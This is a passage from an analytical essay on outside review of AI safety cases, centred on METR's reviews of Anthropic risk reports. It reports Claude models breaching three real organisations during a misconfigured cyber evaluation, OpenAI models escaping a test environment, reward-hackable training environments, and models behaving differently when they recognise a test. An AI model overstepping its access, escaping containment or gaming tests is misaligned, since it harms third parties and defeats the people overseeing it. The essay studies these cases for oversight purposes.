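Anthropic followed up selectively with people whose answers implied a higher risk. Suppose two employees had misread the question in a way that made the model seem dangerous, and two in a way that made it seem safe. Following up this way would correct only the first two, so the model would look safer than it should, even if nobody applied any pressure. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had applied strong pressure, though METR saw only summaries of the conversations.

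METR also objected to the step from the survey to the conclusion. Even if a model can't replace researchers entirely, it might run all the experiments while people choose the direction, and that could speed up AI development dangerously. This is an undercutting defeater, since all 16 employees could have answered the survey question correctly and the conclusion still wouldn't follow.

METR still agreed with the conclusion, largely because of evidence from outside the report. It had tested the model itself, and the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible claim that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. This public use is fairly good evidence, because many people were trying to get as much work out of the model as they could. But, as with the Big Test, the people deciding on the release in February could not have had that evidence.

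### Two sign-offs compared

METR (2026) had also reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, publishing both reviews in March. Sabotage here means actions the model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the later version.

| | Automated R&D | Sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | A small team at METR | METR |
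| Access | Unpublished supplement, survey questions, an internal review, correspondence | Unredacted report, a draft internal review, answers to over two dozen questions |
| Time | 6 March to 27 April | Versions of 11 February and 3 March, reviews published 12 March |
| Standards | Graded for rigour and for information, with agreement recorded separately | Adequacy of information and analytical rigour |
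| Unresolved objections | Four significant, three minor | Some places where more analysis would improve the report |
| Limits | Opus 4.6 and less capable models | The version of 3 March, with a new review if the public version differed materially |

A reader who lacked any of this information could easily conclude too much. For example, Anthropic used AI research as an early indicator for other fields because it assumed that a model would automate AI research first. METR, the reviewer, thought this was probably right but didn't investigate it deeply, because it lacked expertise in fields such as cybersecurity and biological weapons. If the review had been anonymous, a reader might have assumed that a biologist had checked the assumption.

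The mistake about the survey shows why access matters. A reviewer who had only the risk report would have read that no participant thought the model met the threshold. She would have had no reason to object, so her silence would have been very little evidence that the claim was true.

The dates show that METR finished its review after the model's release. Without them, a reader might think the review had helped Anthropic decide whether to release the model.

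METR's standards are unusually informative because they separate agreement with a claim from the quality of the argument for it. METR agreed that the risk was very low but found that Anthropic hadn't shown this, and reporting only the agreement would have hidden that finding. Standards can also change between reviews. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, complains that Anthropic made its threshold for help with new biological and chemical weapons harder to reach, and that the model's system card (the document in which a developer reports its tests of a model) called the change a clarification. The new threshold may be more sensible, but a reader can't tell whether a model that stays below it would also have stayed below the old one.

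Listing unresolved objections lets readers judge how much each one matters. METR calls an issue "significant" if it creates meaningful uncertainty about a claim but doesn't affect the report's main conclusion. Someone who cares about a different conclusion, such as whether Opus 4.6 could greatly speed up research, might find the same issue decisive. Resolved objections are useful too. METR (2026) published two versions of its review in May and recommended the original, which includes the objection about the miscounted answer. METR removed that objection from the updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

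The table lists no expiry date for either sign-off, but both have limits. The R&D review explicitly excludes Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model Anthropic was already training in February. By the time METR published, its sign-off no longer covered the model readers had most reason to worry about. METR's report on the four companies states its time limit more directly. Its assessment window ran from 16 February to 16 March, so readers can see that it used no evidence from April.

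### An objection that arrived in July

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Anadolu Agency reported that the misconfigured evaluations dated back to April and that the models had breached three organisations. The models were supposed to attack imaginary targets in a closed environment run by another company, but somebody had left it connected to the internet.

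No system card for a released model would have dealt with this, because such a card covers the public version, which has safeguards against cyberattacks. The evaluators were deliberately using models without those safeguards, so the claim that needed a safety case was that the test was safe to run. Offshore, a single duty holder would have had to answer for that claim, but here one company supplied the model and another the environment, so each could easily assume that the other had checked.

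The evaluation company could have raised the objection first by checking its own network settings. Anthropic could have asked for proof that the environment was closed before it supplied a model without safeguards. Neither needed a new method, so I would call the objection overlooked rather than impossible to foresee. The three organisations had the strongest interest in raising it, but nobody could have consulted them because nobody knew they would be involved.

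After the first incident, there was also a record of what the models had done. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company watched some high-risk evaluations live but generally used automated reviews of a sample of transcripts afterwards. If three transcripts out of 10,000 show a model on the real internet, a review of a random 5% has only about a 14% chance of including any of them.

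Anthropic learned of the objection because of an accident at OpenAI, which disclosed in July that its models had escaped from a closed test environment. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to investigate.

The network connection looks more conspicuous in hindsight than it was at the time, when Anthropic had many other things to worry about. From April it had made security a company-wide priority, moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy and pausing most new product features. But the rule "if safety depends on an environment being closed, check that it is closed before each run" doesn't depend on knowing about the accident, and it would have been good advice in March. Anthropic says it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, when it needed several. Anyone could have asked what would happen if the configuration was wrong.

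Anthropic writes that its earlier security work missed "evaluations—and third-party evaluations above all". The company had searched hard for weaknesses but left out a whole category. Its argument depended on its list of places to protect being complete, and a reviewer who read that list might have noticed that outside testers weren't on it.

The company paused its external cyber evaluations and asked every organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to new practices. Evaluators should normally allow no internet access, and should check this before every evaluation. They should confirm that the task is possible, because models often look for other routes when it isn't. They should state what is in scope and phrase the limits as instructions, not descriptions of the environment. They should also monitor each run live and end it if the model goes out of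 scope.

These practices address the objection well, mainly because they no longer depend on one setting being right. They are less helpful for finding the next neglected category. Anthropic said it would extend the guidance beyond evaluations and was planning an independent review with METR. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* notes that OpenAI had already published METR's review of OpenAI's own incident.

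### Models change after the review

AI developers retrain and replace their models frequently, so they often argue that a new model is safe by comparing it with one they have already assessed. For example, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how Anthropic extended its assessment of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 to future models within a stated scope. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 relies on the company's judgement that an earlier model, Fable 5, posed very low alignment risk, which is the risk of a model acting against its developer's intentions. The card reports that Opus 5 is no more capable overall than Fable 5 and shows no new concerning alignment properties.

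Approving a model because it is no more capable than its approved predecessor is reasonable for one step, and it saves reviewers from starting again. But a model that is no more capable overall can still be better at something dangerous. And if each comparison has an independent 5% chance of missing an important change for the worse, the chance of missing at least one over ten successive models is about 40%. If the first model's assessment was wrong, every later assessment that builds on it may be wrong too. A board should therefore ask when reviewers last examined a model without relying on its predecessor.

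The same model can also need two sign-offs. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as one model in two forms with different levels of safeguards. A red team that fails to get harmful answers from Fable 5.1 may have learned a lot about its extra safeguards but very little about Mythos 5.1.

Use can reveal problems that a review couldn't. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that employees' limited use of a model trained for long tasks exposed new kinds of failure that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and restored limited access. This is a good example of provisional acceptance, and evidence that the earlier tests had a low probability of detecting failures that develop over a long task.

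### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a lift, an AI model might behave differently when it is being inspected. Suppose a model takes a harmful action in 2% of the tasks it doesn't recognise as tests, and in none of those it does. If it recognises 80% of the tests, the red team will see harmful actions in only 0.4% of them. The rate in real use could be five times as high.

OpenAI's guidelines tell developers to track how often models recognise tests and to set thresholds that block a run. If the limit were 10%, the model in this example would show harmful actions in at least 1.8% of tests, which is close to the true rate. But the limit works only if recognition is measured accurately, and a model may recognise a test without giving any sign of it. Whoever decides whether to accept the safety case should ask for the recognition rate along with the results, and ask how the testers measured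 it.

The July incidents involved the opposite mistake. The models had been told that they had no internet access. Anthropic's preliminary view is that they may have explained away later evidence that the internet was real and kept believing they were in a simulation. Anthropic also blames a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task, and hasn't settled how much the models had worked out. If Anthropic is right, even a model that behaves well whenever it believes the consequences are real can do damage, because it may mistake real consequences for simulated ones.

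### When objections become cheap

OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models continuously attack its containment systems, to check that these hold against what its models can do. This makes objections easier to find, but also makes old reviews go out of date. If a red team used the best model available in May and found nothing, its search may no longer count as a severe test in November, when a stronger model could find in an hour what the team missed. A sign-off should therefore state which models the reviewers used.

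People still have to decide what to do about the problems models find. Anthropic runs automated checks on its training environments, in which a model attempts a task and is rewarded for the result. By spring 2026 it was producing environments faster than it could vet them, and a person had to review each one the checks flagged. In April it stopped changing its environments for about a month and flagged over 10% of them for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which kept faulty environments in use longer.

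A developer with a machine that produces 1,000 objections a day can meet the survival rule's answer condition only if people can check 1,000 answers a day. If they can check only 100, the developer has to delay the model, check carelessly or look for fewer objections, and the answer condition makes the last option the most tempting.

### Evaluators on the inside

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to accepting them. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. There was already a small precedent. A METR researcher had spent weeks working inside Anthropic with access to internal systems, according to METR's June progress report (METR, 2026).

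The main advantage of an embedded reviewer is that they can start during training. METR's review of the R&D section took just over seven weeks, and OpenAI had been planning to release GPT-6.1 Astra about a month after GPT-6 Astra. A reviewer who starts when the model is finished will either delay the release or report after it. An embedded reviewer can also ask the engineers questions that an outsider wouldn't know to ask.

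The evaluator may also come to think like the engineers, and she will want the company to let her stay. After six months of helping to improve a safety case, she will find it harder to conclude that the approach was wrong from the start. This is a reason to also have critics who take no part in developing the model and don't depend on the company for their next job. They should come from several organisations. METR wrote every outside review compared here, so a blind spot at METR could affect them all.

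Illinois will require audits from 2028. A legal duty is harder to drop than a promise, especially when a company is short of money or behind its rivals. But if auditors only check that a company followed its own safety plan, they could approve a plan that doesn't mention outside testers. The date is also far off at the industry's current speed. Anthropic went from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5.5 between February and September 2026.

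Until then, developers mostly decide whether anyone reviews them. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in choosing Anthropic's board, could have requested an external review of the company's August 2026 risk report. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*, said it hadn't and thought it should at least do so next time. Anthropic's report covered events up to 15 July, about two weeks before the company disclosed the three incidents.

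### Secrets and delays

Developers have good reasons to keep some things confidential, since details of a weakness could help an attacker and details of a training method could help a rival. But METR's reviews suggest that confidentiality hinders outside criticism less than it seems to, because a reviewer can read the unredacted documents and tell the public whether the hidden parts matter. METR did this in its report on the four companies, stating that, except where noted, they had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

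Confidentiality doesn't justify all the control that Anthropic had over METR's R&D review. Anthropic could redact sensitive information, which seems fair, and it made no redactions. It could also veto publication. Suppose a reviewer examines ten risk reports and finds four of them inadequate, and the developers veto those four reviews. The public then sees six favourable reviews and can't tell that four are missing. In this case, METR was free to say throughout that a review was under way, so people might have noticed if it had never appeared. Anthropic also let METR publish the finding that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate. METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions.

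The argument about speed is stronger. In August, OpenAI said publicly that its new security requirements had caused significant costs and delays to its research (Help Net Security, *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, 2026). It estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. A company that adopts such measures alone may fall behind one that doesn't, and the public gains little if the careless company then builds the most capable model.

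The disadvantage a company faces if it waits while its competitors don't is a better argument for making every company wait than for letting them all hurry. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. That could remove much of the disadvantage, although companies shouldn't be the only ones to choose the standards they are judged by. OpenAI's leaders have also proposed requiring each company to prove that its safeguards are adequate whenever its models are about to pass a set level of capability, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

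They suggest measuring capability partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts what comes next in a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning. InfoCom adds that OpenAI's published figures come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. A company that measures its own model against the threshold also decides when it must produce a safety case. Independent critics would need access to that measurement first, or they might have no safety case to criticise.
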